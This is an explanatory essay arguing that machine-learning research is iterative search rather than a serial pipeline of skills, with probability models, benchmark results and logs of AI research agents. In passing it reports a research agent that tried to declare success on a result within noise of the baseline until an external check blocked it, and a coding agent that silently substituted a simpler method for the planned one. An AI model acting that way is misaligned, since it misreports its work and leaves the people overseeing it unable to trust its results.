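# Machine learning research as iterative search rather than a serial pipeline of skills

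## The serial pipeline model of research skill

In machine learning, programs learn tasks from examples, and researchers look for ways to make them learn better. Most of this research is experimental. A researcher changes something about how a program learns, trains it again and measures whether it improved. People who hire researchers, and people who forecast when AI systems will do such research unaided, want to predict success on whole projects from tests of separate abilities. An old and simple method is to multiply the test scores together, as if a project used each ability once and in a fixed order. On the rival view, a project is a search in which the researcher repeats the same few activities many times and uses each result to decide what to do next.

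### A small project and the skills in it

Suppose a program identifies bird species in photographs and gets 90% of new photographs right. A researcher hypothesizes that it has seen too few birds at odd angles and that training it on rotated copies of the photographs it learned from would help. She writes the code that makes the copies, trains the program again for a few hours, and finds that it now gets 91.5% right. She still has to judge whether the gain came from the rotation or from chance in the second training run, and then decide whether to keep the change.

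A *component skill* is one separately testable ability used in research, such as proposing hypotheses, implementing an experiment or interpreting its result. How to divide research into skills is partly a matter of choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, uses two broad abilities: implementation (coding, debugging and running experiments) and research taste (choosing problems and experiments and drawing conclusions). *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores design, implementation, execution and conclusion. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses seven stages, from literature review to paper writing. Three skills are enough for the bird project: having a good hypothesis, implementing it correctly, and recognising success when the results show it. A *candidate* is a hypothesis together with its implementation,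 ready to be tested and then kept or rejected.

Researchers use two separate scores. The *validation score* is the one the researcher sees while she works, here the accuracy on photographs she leaves out of training but checks after every change. The *test score* is the accuracy on other photographs that play no part in her choices. Anyone who tries enough changes will find one that happens to suit the validation photographs, so the test score is needed to show whether a gain is real.

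*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an *AI research agent* as a system driven by a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some agents work as a pipeline and others as a loop. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) contrasts The AI Scientist, in which a linear chain of agents takes a project from idea through experiments and writing to automated review, with Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research, in which a single agent repeatedly edits one training file and checks the results against a validation score.

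### Multiplying the skills

A *composition model* is a rule that predicts success on whole projects from component-skill scores. The *serial pipeline model* is the composition model in which a project uses each skill once, in a fixed order, and succeeds only if every stage succeeds:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here $n$ is the number of skills, $p_i$ is the probability that stage $i$ succeeds, and $P$ is the probability that the whole project succeeds.

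Take a researcher whose hypotheses are good with probability 0.2, who implements a hypothesis correctly with probability 0.8, and who recognises a real success with probability 0.9. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144, or about one time in seven. Out of 1,000 such attempts, 800 start from a hypothesis that was never going to work. Coding errors spoil 40 of the remaining 200. That leaves 160 good candidates, so the *yield*, the probability that one attempt produces a good candidate, is 0.16. The researcher overlooks 16 of those and ends with 144 successes. (The 0.9 covers only good candidates. How often she would mistake one of the 840 bad candidates for a success is a separate number, and the formula has no place for it.)

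By the same arithmetic, perfect interpretation would raise $P$ only to 0.16 and perfect coding only to 0.18, while doubling the share of good hypotheses would raise it to 0.288.

William Shockley proposed a model of this form in 1957 to explain why a few scientists publish so much more than the rest. As the essay *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* recounts, he listed eight hurdles: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting through the changes a journal demands. He proposed that a person's rate of publication is proportional to the product of their probabilities of clearing each hurdle. Someone 50% better than average at every hurdle would then publish about 25 times as much ($1.5^8 \approx 25.6$), and someone hopeless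 at a single hurdle would publish next to nothing. Shockley found a lopsided distribution of publication rates in real laboratories, as a product of many independent factors would give. This is weak evidence for the hurdles, because early success also attracts money and collaborators, which alone can produce the same skew, as readers who commented on the essay pointed out.

### Why people multiply

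The main attraction of the pipeline model is that it needs fewer measurements. Testing ten possible tools or models separately at each of three stages takes 30 measurements, whereas testing every combination takes 1,000. In *Atlas*, a study of how to choose models for multi-stage AI systems, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) describe a real system that retrieves documents, ranks them and writes an answer. It had 72 possible configurations, and adding a router and a revision loop raised the number to 1,728. Separate scores also help identify why a result is weak. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when an agent picks its own question and writes the whole paper, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both.

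Multiplication also shows how quickly small weaknesses compound. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, a task counts as solved only if every checkpoint passes, so an agent that passes each of 12 checkpoints with probability 0.95 would solve the task only about 54% of the time. Kon and colleagues saw this effect in practice. Among the attempts for which they ran the agents' code, the share that passed fell from 20.6% after a check for cheating to 3.7% once the design and conclusion also had to be right, and to 0.2% once the code had to be both correct and executable. The agents date from early 2025 and their absolute scores are out of date, but a chain of requirements produces this pattern of decline.

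If a long task is a chain of many small steps, each of which can end the attempt, the chance of success should fall exponentially with the task's length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fitted early data well, with length measured by the time a human needs. The tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since withdrawn the claim of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a newer analysis in which the risk of failure per unit of work falls as the task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve both analyses rely on cannot establish whether the risk within a task is constant or falling. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but half the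 tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of four. Across all tasks, 67% of attempts survive the first hour, and the hourly survival rate later climbs above 80%, so the risk seems to fall although it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two cases, given some assumptions that the data cannot check. Zhao's reanalysis using repeated runs finds no clear sign of a falling risk in any model, and in one release of the data it points to a rising risk for five frontier models. It is therefore still disputed whether agents fail at a constant rate, as the simplest model of a chain of equal steps predicts.

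### What the multiplication takes for granted

The formula is exact for a project that meets six conditions, which are best considered separately because a project can meet some and not others.

In the serial pipeline model, each skill is used once. If the bird researcher's code crashes and she fixes it, she has used implementation twice. The 0.8 could instead be the probability that her code is correct after debugging, but then that factor contains a small loop. If she can also repeat the whole attempt, her chance of success on the project is no longer 0.144.

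In the serial pipeline model, work moves one way, from hypothesis to code to interpretation, and a failure at any stage ends the project. Some systems behave this way even though they are free to turn back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those 68. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents turn back and recover.

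The serial pipeline model assumes a single candidate idea. When a researcher has several, it is unclear which value to use for $p_1$, the probability of success at the first stage. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), the AI systems could propose any number of ideas per paper. The evaluation reports the average score across all ideas and the score of the best idea, which the evaluators picked afterwards using a checklist that the systems never saw. The average describes a researcher who picks at random, and the best-idea score describes one who always picks the best idea, so neither measures the ability to pick.

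The formula does not account for what the researcher learns from earlier attempts. If rotated, mirrored and tilted photographs all fail, it still assigns the next hypothesis a probability of 0.2, although the researcher now has good reason to stop testing ideas about angles.

The serial pipeline model ignores time and money, so an attempt that takes an hour and one that takes a month both score 0.144. But each stage score was measured at a particular budget. Kon and colleagues gave their agents at most 40 minutes per task, while Jiang and colleagues allowed 48 hours for the experimental stage alone. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra time lets a researcher learn from her results more often, whereas extra machines only let her test more ideas at once.

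Finally, each stage has a fixed probability of success, whatever happened before it and whatever comes to light after it. The "after" is easy to overlook. An implausible result often sends a researcher back to her code, where she finds the bug, so whether the implementation ends up correct depends partly on her skill at interpretation. As for the "before", probability theory permits multiplication in general only if each factor is conditional on the earlier successes:

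$$P = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)$$

where $A_1$ stands for a good hypothesis, $A_2$ for correct code and $A_3$ for a success recognised. Separate tests need not supply those conditional numbers, and the error can go in either direction.

If some projects are harder than others, successes at different skills tend to occur on the same projects, so multiplying the average success rates gives too low an estimate of overall success. For example, suppose half of a researcher's projects are easy and half are hard. She gets the hypothesis and the code right independently, each with probability 0.9 on easy projects and 0.3 on hard ones. Her average success rate on each skill is 0.6 and the product is 0.36, but her true overall rate is the average of 0.81 and 0.09, which is 0.45.

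Multiplying stage accuracies overestimates success when a stage counts as passed but its output is worse than the clean input a tester would give the next stage. Gravara and colleagues describe a language model that answers a question correctly with the passages one ranking tool selects and fails with the passages from another. They ranked configurations by the product of their separate stage accuracies and compared that ranking with measured accuracy. The correlation was 0.295 for the plain chain (1 would be perfect agreement), 0.186 with a router, and 0.068 with a router and a loop. These were question-answering systems, and Gravara and colleagues were promoting a rival predictor, but 0.295 is still low for a plain chain. In a small pilot in *Planner-as-Router* (2026), multiplication predicted 43.1% success for one multi-agent workflow, but the measured rate was 27.8%.

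Research agents also do worse when their inputs are imperfect. Jiang and colleagues ran three agents through a project twice, once continuously and once stage by stage with inputs taken from a published paper. The stagewise runs scored higher by 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points out of 100. This result is consistent with the pipeline model, which also predicts that a bad plan will ruin the experiments after it. But a stage score obtained with clean inputs measures performance under conditions an agent will seldom meet when working on its own. The evidence for the size of the gap comes from a single published paper.

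### Where the model fits

The formula works best when someone else has already done the searching. Suppose a paper has established that rotated copies help, and the bird researcher only has to write the code and confirm the gain. She has one hypothesis, which is known to be good, and the order of work is given, so her chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Kon and colleagues observed that their agents often managed routine procedures, such as running existing scripts, but struggled with complex experiments.

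Administrative workflows fit the serial model even more closely. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that an automated system successfully created orders in a hospital's electronic records in 97.08% of attempts. If failures were independent, a workflow with five such calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and one with ten about 74%. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the same calculation for components in series but warns that failures are often not independent, because components share models, data or infrastructure.

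### Cycles, branches, feedback and abandonment

Research without a recipe differs from the pipeline in four ways. A *cycle* is one pass through the loop of hypothesis, implementation, experiment, interpretation and decision. The attempt worth 0.144 is one cycle, and a project may contain dozens or hundreds.

A *branch* is one of several lines of work that a researcher keeps open at the same time. The bird researcher might try rotated photographs, train a larger network and clean up mislabelled pictures in parallel, shifting her effort towards whichever looks best.

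*Feedback* is the influence of a result on earlier decisions in the chain. If she finds that rotation helped only with small, distant birds, she may suspect image resolution, and her next hypothesis is no longer a fresh draw with probability 0.2. *Backtracking* is going back to an earlier decision and choosing differently.

*Abandonment* is the decision to drop a direction before it has reached a result. Shockley's list includes knowing when to stop and write up, but that means stopping after a success. A reader of the essay on his model proposed another hurdle between recognising a result and writing it up, which is to see that a promising direction will not succeed in reasonable time and drop it. In the pipeline model a dropped direction is a failed project, but in a search, dropping it frees time and computing power for another branch. The value of this depends on the *search policy*,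 the rule that decides which candidate to work on next and when to stop.

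## What a research project looks like cycle by cycle

A cycle uses the same skills as the serial pipeline, in nearly the same order. At the end, though, the researcher uses the result to choose what to work on next. She may go back to the code, the design of the experiment, the hypothesis, or even the choice of question.

### One pass through the loop

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe such a cycle in full in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They asked an agent to design an unusual kind of image-recognition network and let it work for about ten weeks. The agent chose and ran every experiment, while people set the project's phases, fixed breakdowns and occasionally steered its direction.

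The agent starts each cycle by reading its log of what it has already tried. It uses the log, and in later phases published papers as well, to form a hypothesis, which is a single change to the network with a written reason for expecting it to help. It then edits the code or settings, checks that the network stays within its size limit, and logs the planned change before running anything. The experiment trains the changed network on a set of images and produces a validation score and a record of how training went. If the score beats that of the current best network, the agent always keeps the change and builds on it in the next cycle. Otherwise, it undoes the change.

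Editing the code typically took the agent less than a minute, while the median training run took about two and a half hours and the longest about six days. Queueing and training together filled roughly 90% of the ten weeks. Testing a poor hypothesis therefore takes much longer than producing one.

### Where each result sends the work

A human researcher has more options than keeping a change or undoing it. In the bird project, they might look like this:

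| What she sees | Where she returns | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes, or the score is implausible | Implementation | Finds the bug in the code that rotates the photographs |
| The score rises slightly, perhaps by chance | Experiment | Trains the program several more times with and without the rotated copies |
| A sound experiment shows no gain | Hypothesis | Tries higher image resolution instead |
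| Sound experiments on many related ideas show no gain | Question | Stops working on this source of error |

It is often hard to tell which row applies. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a run misses its target, the cause may lie in the researcher's reading of the task, the data, the model's design, the training settings, the computers, or several of these together. The evidence may also arrive hours after the mistake. In the paper's system, AiScientist (not The AI Scientist), a coordinating agent reads the records of each run and picks the next step. It can have the code patched, change the data processing or settings, rerun the experiment, or return to the original analysis if an assumption proves false.

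Going back further than a failure requires wastes good work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a system of six agents that covered the stages from idea to paper outline, with a separate coding agent to run the experiments. At first the system gave each idea a single hypothesis, and even a minor coding error could make it revise the whole idea. Trehan and Chopra then had it write a set of hypotheses for each idea, so that one could fail without the system having to revise the idea.

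Sometimes a project should return to an earlier step but does not. In one project, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one when a training run had completed only 1% of its steps. The agent changed the hypothesis under test because of an implementation difficulty, although no results so far counted against the original. In another case, the system went on to test a hypothesis although its baseline, the existing method that the new one was meant to beat, was performing 95% below established results. A comparison with a broken baseline shows nothing, so the system should have returned to the code.

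In one such case, a new design crashed at the start of training. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent traced the crash to an unused part of the network, fixed it with a one-line change and resubmitted the job.

### Two origins of the loop view

The loop view is older than AI agents. One version comes from the study of industrial innovation and another from the psychology of reasoning.

In 1986 Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, attacked what they called the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. According to the historical study *The Linear Model of Innovation*, nobody had documented the model's source, and the writers who used or criticised it mostly took it for granted, though some trace it to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American science policy.

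Kline and Rosenberg objected mainly that the linear model has no feedback paths. They argued that only people who knew everything would get a design right the first time, and that everyone else learns from shortcomings and failures. They also thought that most innovation begins with a design rather than with research, and draws on knowledge that people in the firm already have.

Their replacement, the *chain-linked model*, has five paths. The central chain runs from a potential market through invention, detailed design and testing, and production to sale. The second path is a set of feedback links from later steps to earlier ones and from users to the next round of design. The third connects science to the whole chain instead of placing it at the start. Kline and Rosenberg give the example of an engineer who wants a carburettor that mixes fuel and air more finely. She first considers the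 devices she already knows, then asks colleagues, searches the literature and consults experts. She starts new research only if all of these fail. The other two paths connect industry and research more directly, for instance when industry supplies scientists with new instruments.

Their evidence is a collection of cases. The Boeing 707 succeeded partly because Boeing quickly corrected its early misjudgements of the aircraft's size and range. John Enos studied four oil-refining processes and found that later improvements cut costs considerably faster than the 1.5% a year that came from initially introducing a process. These cases are good evidence that returning to earlier work matters, but they concern commercial products and do not show how often people go back.

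The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar found a similar loop in the reasoning of individuals. In experiments they published in 1988, people tried to discover a rule. In one phase, the subjects had to suggest hypotheses before they could run any tests, and some failed to think of the correct rule. They found it only later, by generalising from the results of their own experiments. The serial pipeline model does not allow a later stage to make up for a failure at the first.

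Klahr and Dunbar concluded that discovery is a search through two spaces. The *hypothesis space* contains the explanations a person might propose, and the *experiment space* contains the tests she might run. In Klahr's later summary, each space has its own accumulated knowledge, ways of moving between options, and rules of thumb that narrow the search. The bird researcher moves through the hypothesis space when she switches her explanation from angles to image resolution. She moves through the experiment space when she measures accuracy separately for near and distant birds instead of on all photographs together. What she finds in one space affects where she looks in the other.

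Schunn and Klahr (1995) later added a space of ways to represent data and a space of experimental paradigms, or general kinds of experiment, in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*. Two spaces may therefore be too few, and a test of "hypothesis generation" may leave out much of what produces hypotheses. The main limitation of the 1988 experiments is that they used a puzzle with a correct answer, whereas an ML project seldom has a single rule to find and its researchers may not know when they are finished.

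### Nearly a million trials in structural biology

To see how working scientists divide their effort, we need records of their projects, including the failures, rather than puzzle experiments. *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) uses such records from a group of large structural-biology laboratories. Between 2000 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion on a programme for these laboratories to determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and it required them to collect and share their data. Zhuo treats each protein as a project and each experimental attempt at its structure as a trial.

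Each trial was a pipeline of stages, and a failure at any stage ended it. About 98% of trials failed, but the laboratories could try the same protein again or turn to another. Their records cover 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins.

The laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times. About three-quarters of all trials therefore went to the other 29%, which averaged roughly seven trials each. They published structures for 10,501 different proteins, about 3% of those they attempted.

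They also used past results to decide where to work next. From 2005 the four largest laboratories fitted statistical models to the outcomes of earlier trials to predict whether a new trial would succeed, and refitted them as results came in. Zhuo reconstructed these predictions and looked for a rule to explain the laboratories' choices. The best-fitting rule scores each possible trial by its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, with a discount for proteins the laboratory had last tried long ago. On average it gave a likelihood of 70% to 84% to the trials the laboratories ran and less than 0.5% to those they passed over.

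The bonus explains why the laboratories often tried proteins with very poor odds of success. Even a failed trial on a little-understood protein gives information that can improve later choices. When Zhuo simulated the same laboratories without the bonus, they published 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations.

The 51% depends on the model, which assumes, among other things, that Zhuo's reconstruction is close to what the laboratories believed and that they never stopped a trial before it failed. The counts of trials and proteins do not depend on the model. They are strong evidence that the laboratories repeated trials and shifted their effort, but they show less about how scientists revise a hypothesis, because the question was always what shape a molecule has.

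### What the logs of AI agents contain

AI agents can record every cycle of an ML project. Chen and colleagues had AiScientist work on a competition task, detecting insults, for 23 hours without human help. It completed 74 cycles, about one every 19 minutes, and 18 of them (24%) produced a new best score. The score rose from 0.903 to 0.982, measured as AUC, which here is the probability that the program ranks a random insult above a random harmless comment.

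Some new bests would occur by luck. Suppose the 74 cycles had been unrelated attempts, all equally likely to come out on top. The second would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would beat both earlier ones with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of new bests, counting the first attempt, would be

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{74} \approx 4.9$$

AiScientist had 18, so its later candidates almost certainly built on its earlier ones. It is less clear how much of the improvement was real, because 0.982 is a validation score and the agent saw its validation score throughout the run. The result also comes from a single run, which Chen and colleagues use as their opening illustration.

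Their wider experiments support the idea that cycles build on each other. On 22 competition tasks, AiScientist reached medal standard in 81.82% of runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files in which its agents recorded plans, failures and results, that figure fell by 31.82 percentage points. The agents still nearly always produced a valid entry, but they were much worse at improving it.

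More cycles do not guarantee a better result. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce published papers from scratch, a simpler agent designed to keep iterating scored 20.60 out of 100 at a cost of $27.44 per task, while AiScientist, using the same language model, scored 30.52 at $15.67. AiScientist's higher-scoring attempts spent more steps on checking and fewer on experiments than its lower-scoring ones.

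Safdar and Saadeldin's log covers a longer project and lists the outcome of every hypothesis. Their agent worked on three standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with 10, 100 and 1,000 categories.

| Phase | Hypotheses tested | Changes kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, with access to published research | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 | 32% |
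| ImageNet-1K | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| All phases | 111 | 35 | 32% |

The agent submitted about 150 training jobs for these 111 hypotheses, so it repeated the experiment step more often than the hypothesis step. About 20 of the jobs ended within five minutes, some because of faulty launches.

The 32% probably overstates how many changes helped. Nine of the 35 raised accuracy by 0.05 percentage points or less, at most five images in 10,000, and Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted experiment to check for luck. The useful changes also varied widely in how much they helped. On CIFAR-10, the first, which added a standard component to the network, contributed 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained.

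The share of successes also fell as the easy gains ran out. In the first phase the agent kept 4 of its first 6 changes, 5 of the next 7, and 6 of the remaining 29. A success rate for "proposing hypotheses" measured early in the project would have been much too high for most of it.

After each rejected change, the agent's rule was to form a new hypothesis about the current best network, and it never restarted from an abandoned version. It did reopen some settled decisions after the team moved the project from CIFAR-10 to the harder CIFAR-100 and told it to retune the training. On CIFAR-10 it had gained 0.68 points by switching off two techniques that blend training images together, and on CIFAR-100 it gained 0.77 points by switching a mild version of one of them back on. Larger changes of direction came from people. After the 29 nearly fruitless hypotheses, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent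 access to published research, and the share of its hypotheses that changed the code, not only the settings, rose from 5% to 76%. They had also given it permission to edit the code and told it to look for new mechanisms, so the increase can't be attributed to the literature alone.

Trehan and Chopra report their results by idea rather than by cycle. They took four ideas through six runs, using language models from 2025. Three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The idea was to detect attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training by measuring how much its answers vary in meaning. The paper's main contribution was to show why that approach fails, so the fourth idea would also count as a failure if the project were judged by whether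 the detector works.

When an experiment failed, their system's *revision agent* was supposed to decide whether to revise the idea, revise the hypotheses, or ask another language model for advice. It seldom ran, because people ended most failed experiments before it could act. One idea in four survived, but that is almost no evidence of how well an AI system can choose which step to return to.

The success rates in these records measure different things. A structural biology trial succeeded if it led to a published structure, while a cycle in the agent logs succeeded if it beat the previous best score. The agent logs also can't prove that research has to be a loop, because the agents were designed to work in one. The laboratories provide better evidence, since they could have divided their trials among proteins in many other ways.

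### Why published papers look like pipelines

ML papers usually present an idea, a method, an experiment and a result, in that order. The researchers seem to have gone through each stage once, so a reader could object that research is not iterative.

A paper is written to justify a conclusion, though, and mostly doesn't need to describe how the researchers reached it. Someone who read only the structural-biology publications would learn about 10,501 proteins and miss the other 325,000 or so. A description of Safdar and Saadeldin's final CIFAR-10 network would need to mention at most the 23 changes the agent kept on that dataset, and could omit the 40 it threw away. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its research agent set 120 records in mathematics. The total counts one final result for each problem and leaves out intermediate improvements, which is a sensible way to count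 records but doesn't show how many cycles each one took.

Papers mostly report hypotheses that worked, so anyone who used them to estimate how often researchers' hypotheses are good would get a probability close to one. In the pipeline model, coding and interpretation would then seem to be the only remaining obstacles.

Language models may learn the same distorted picture, because, as Trehan and Chopra point out, their training data contains few records of failed attempts. They cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observe that the mathematics literature seldom explains why an obvious approach does not work. Épi partly remedies this within its own projects. When it abandons a line of work, it saves the code and the reason for stopping, and it consults those notes when it chooses later experiments.

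## What happens to the arithmetic when skills are used many times

The failed attempts that published papers omit are also missing from the pipeline formula, which gives the bird researcher a single attempt, worth 0.144.

### Independent cycles

Suppose that she runs one cycle after another, that each succeeds with the same probability $p$ whatever happened before, and that the project needs only one success. The project then fails only if every cycle fails, so with $K$ cycles

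$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p = 0.144$ per cycle, her chance of at least one success in ten cycles is $1 - 0.856^{10} = 0.79$. On average, she needs $1/p$, or about seven, cycles to get her first success.

If 40% of her hypotheses were good instead of 20%, $p$ would double to 0.288, and ten cycles would succeed with probability 0.97. If she kept her present skills and ran twenty cycles instead, the probability would be 0.96. These are close because $(1-p)^K$ is roughly $e^{-pK}$ when $p$ is small, which depends only on the product of $p$ and $K$. The pipeline model does not include speed, but working twice as fast doubles the number of cycles she can run in the available time, so it helps nearly as much as having good ideas twice as often.

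Two campaigns at Meta show how much the number of cycles can matter. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes an agent that proposed, coded and tested changes to a model that ranks search suggestions. In the first campaign it tested one candidate at a time and kept 10 of 64. In the second it tested about seven at once and kept 325 of 1,097 in 31 days. The number of changes kept rose 32.5-fold, with a factor of 17 from the larger number of experiments and 1.9 from the higher success rate (29.6% against 15.6%). The campaigns also differed in their scores and budgets, so the comparison can't show what caused the higher success rate.

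As the cycles add up, each skill matters less to the final chance of success. The percentage change in $P$ from a 1% improvement in $p$ is approximately

$$\frac{K p (1-p)^{K-1}}{1 - (1-p)^K}$$

and it is the same for every skill, because $p$ is the product of them all.

| Cycles | Chance of success | Gain in that chance from a 1% better skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.00% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72% |
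| 10 | 0.79 | 0.45% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.16% |

A better skill still saves time however many cycles she runs, because doubling $p$ always halves the average wait for a success. The shrinking effect also depends on the project needing only one success. If the project needs three separate successes, her chance after ten cycles is only 0.16, and a 1% improvement in any skill raises that chance by about 2.2%.

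Assuming that cycles are independent usually overstates the chance of success. Suppose half of her projects are hopeless and the other half have $p = 0.288$. The average is still 0.144, but the chance of succeeding within ten cycles falls from 79% to 48%, because extra cycles don't help the hopeless projects. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a study of modeling the reliability of AI agents, proves that the formula overestimates success whenever repeated attempts share a hidden condition, such as difficulty, that varies from case to case.

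The error can be large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 10,000 recorded attempts by a small language model at each of 128 mathematics problems. On average, 27% of attempts succeeded, so the formula predicts that the model would solve 96% of the problems if it had ten attempts at each. Calculating from each problem's measured success rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

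Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, reports similar gaps for agents that repair software. One agent fixed 76.1% of bugs on the first attempt, which implies 98.6% within three attempts, but the measured figure was 81.2%. Another fixed 33.2% on the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, instead of the predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes the second gap to differences in difficulty between bugs. For the first, Yang proposes that failed attempts stay in the agent's working text and mislead later ones, lowering the success probability of each later attempt to 0.113. Yang chose that value to reproduce the 81.2%, so the match is not independent evidence for the explanation. Differences in difficulty could explain the first gap equally well.

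### A ceiling set by false acceptance

The formula also assumes that the researcher never mistakes a bad candidate for a good one. A *false acceptance* happens when she keeps a bad candidate, or declares the project finished, because she misjudged the result. Suppose she accepts 5% of bad candidates and stops as soon as she accepts anything. In each cycle she makes a correct acceptance with probability $a = 0.16 \times 0.9 = 0.144$ and a false one with probability $b = 0.84 \times 0.05 = 0.042$. In the remaining 81.4% of cycles she rejects the candidate and continues. Her chance of having stopped on a good candidate within $K$ cycles is

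$$S_K = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1 - (1 - a - b)^K\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that she has accepted something, and the fraction is the share of acceptances that are correct. Iyengar derives the same formula for AI systems that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts.

After ten cycles, she has succeeded with probability 0.675, stopped on a bad candidate with probability 0.197, and is still looking with probability 0.128. Twenty cycles raise her chance of success to 0.762, but it can never exceed $0.144 / 0.186 = 0.774$. Even a 5% error rate has a large effect because she can accept a bad candidate in any cycle. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) addresses the general problem with a stopping rule that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a level the user chooses.

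Several improvements to the bird researcher compare as follows:

| Change | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.675 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| She never overlooks a success | 0.709 | 0.783 | 0.792 |
| She accepts 2.5% of bad candidates instead of 5% | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.873 |
| She has twice as many good hypotheses | 0.876 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| She never accepts a bad candidate | 0.789 | 0.955 | 1 |

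Speed is no longer interchangeable with quality. Doubling the number of cycles from ten to twenty gives 0.762, while doubling the share of good hypotheses gives 0.876. Up to 14 cycles, a researcher with twice as many good hypotheses does better than one whose judgement is good enough never to accept a bad candidate. From the fifteenth cycle on, the second researcher does better.

Errors in generating ideas mostly cost time, while errors in judging them set a ceiling. A bad idea that she rejects uses up one cycle, but a bad idea that she accepts ends the project. The word "mostly" is needed because bad ideas also give her judgement more chances to fail. With yield $y$, a probability $r$ of recognising a good candidate and a probability $f$ of accepting a bad one, the odds that an accepted candidate is good are

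$$\frac{y}{1-y} \times \frac{r}{f} = \frac{0.16}{0.84} \times \frac{0.9}{0.05} \approx 3.4$$

Halving $f$ or doubling $y/(1-y)$ doubles these odds. Poor ideas waste time without doing other harm only when $f$ is zero. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models such a case, in which a language model keeps revising its work until a formal verification system approves it. The process can only end in a verified state, so only the time it takes remains to be calculated.

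Less reliable checks produce the ceiling in practice. In Iyengar's data, the language model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems when given enough attempts, but choosing its most common answer got only about 43% right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that wrong programs can pass the tests more often as attempts accumulate, because the easy tasks are solved early, leaving the hard ones. The error rate $f$ also depends on the model being judged as well as on the judge. On one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model and 31% of those from a much stronger one.

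Research agents make false acceptances too. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that its agent tended to write up the first result that looked defensible. In one run, the agent tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, but an external program blocked it and made it continue. Li and colleagues found that some of the changes in their final model had made its score worse when the agent added them. The section "Errors in the score that guides the search" explains how noise in the score causes such mistakes.

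The natural remedy is to accept a candidate only when two independent checks both approve it. This raises the bird researcher's ceiling from 0.774 to 0.984. She overlooks more successes, but her chance after ten cycles still rises from 0.675 to 0.744. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that each additional independent check multiplies the odds of a wrong acceptance by the probability of passing a wrong candidate divided by the probability of passing a right one. Each check therefore lowers those odds whenever wrong candidates are less likely to pass than right ones.

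Real checks often make the same mistakes, which removes much of the gain. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one changed the final success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised it by as much as 4.8 points.

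One experiment appears to contradict the ceiling. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, had a small language model propose rules for scheduling factory jobs and for assigning computing tasks from vehicles to roadside units. They ran 100 sessions of 20 proposals in each domain, paired each session with 20 random rules, and applied three levels of checking to the same proposals. In scheduling, the model's advantage over random rules did not clearly grow with stricter checks, and in the vehicle task it fell from 0.102 to 0.062. Adding the random rules to the model's pool improved the results in scheduling, although the researchers devised that comparison after seeing the data.

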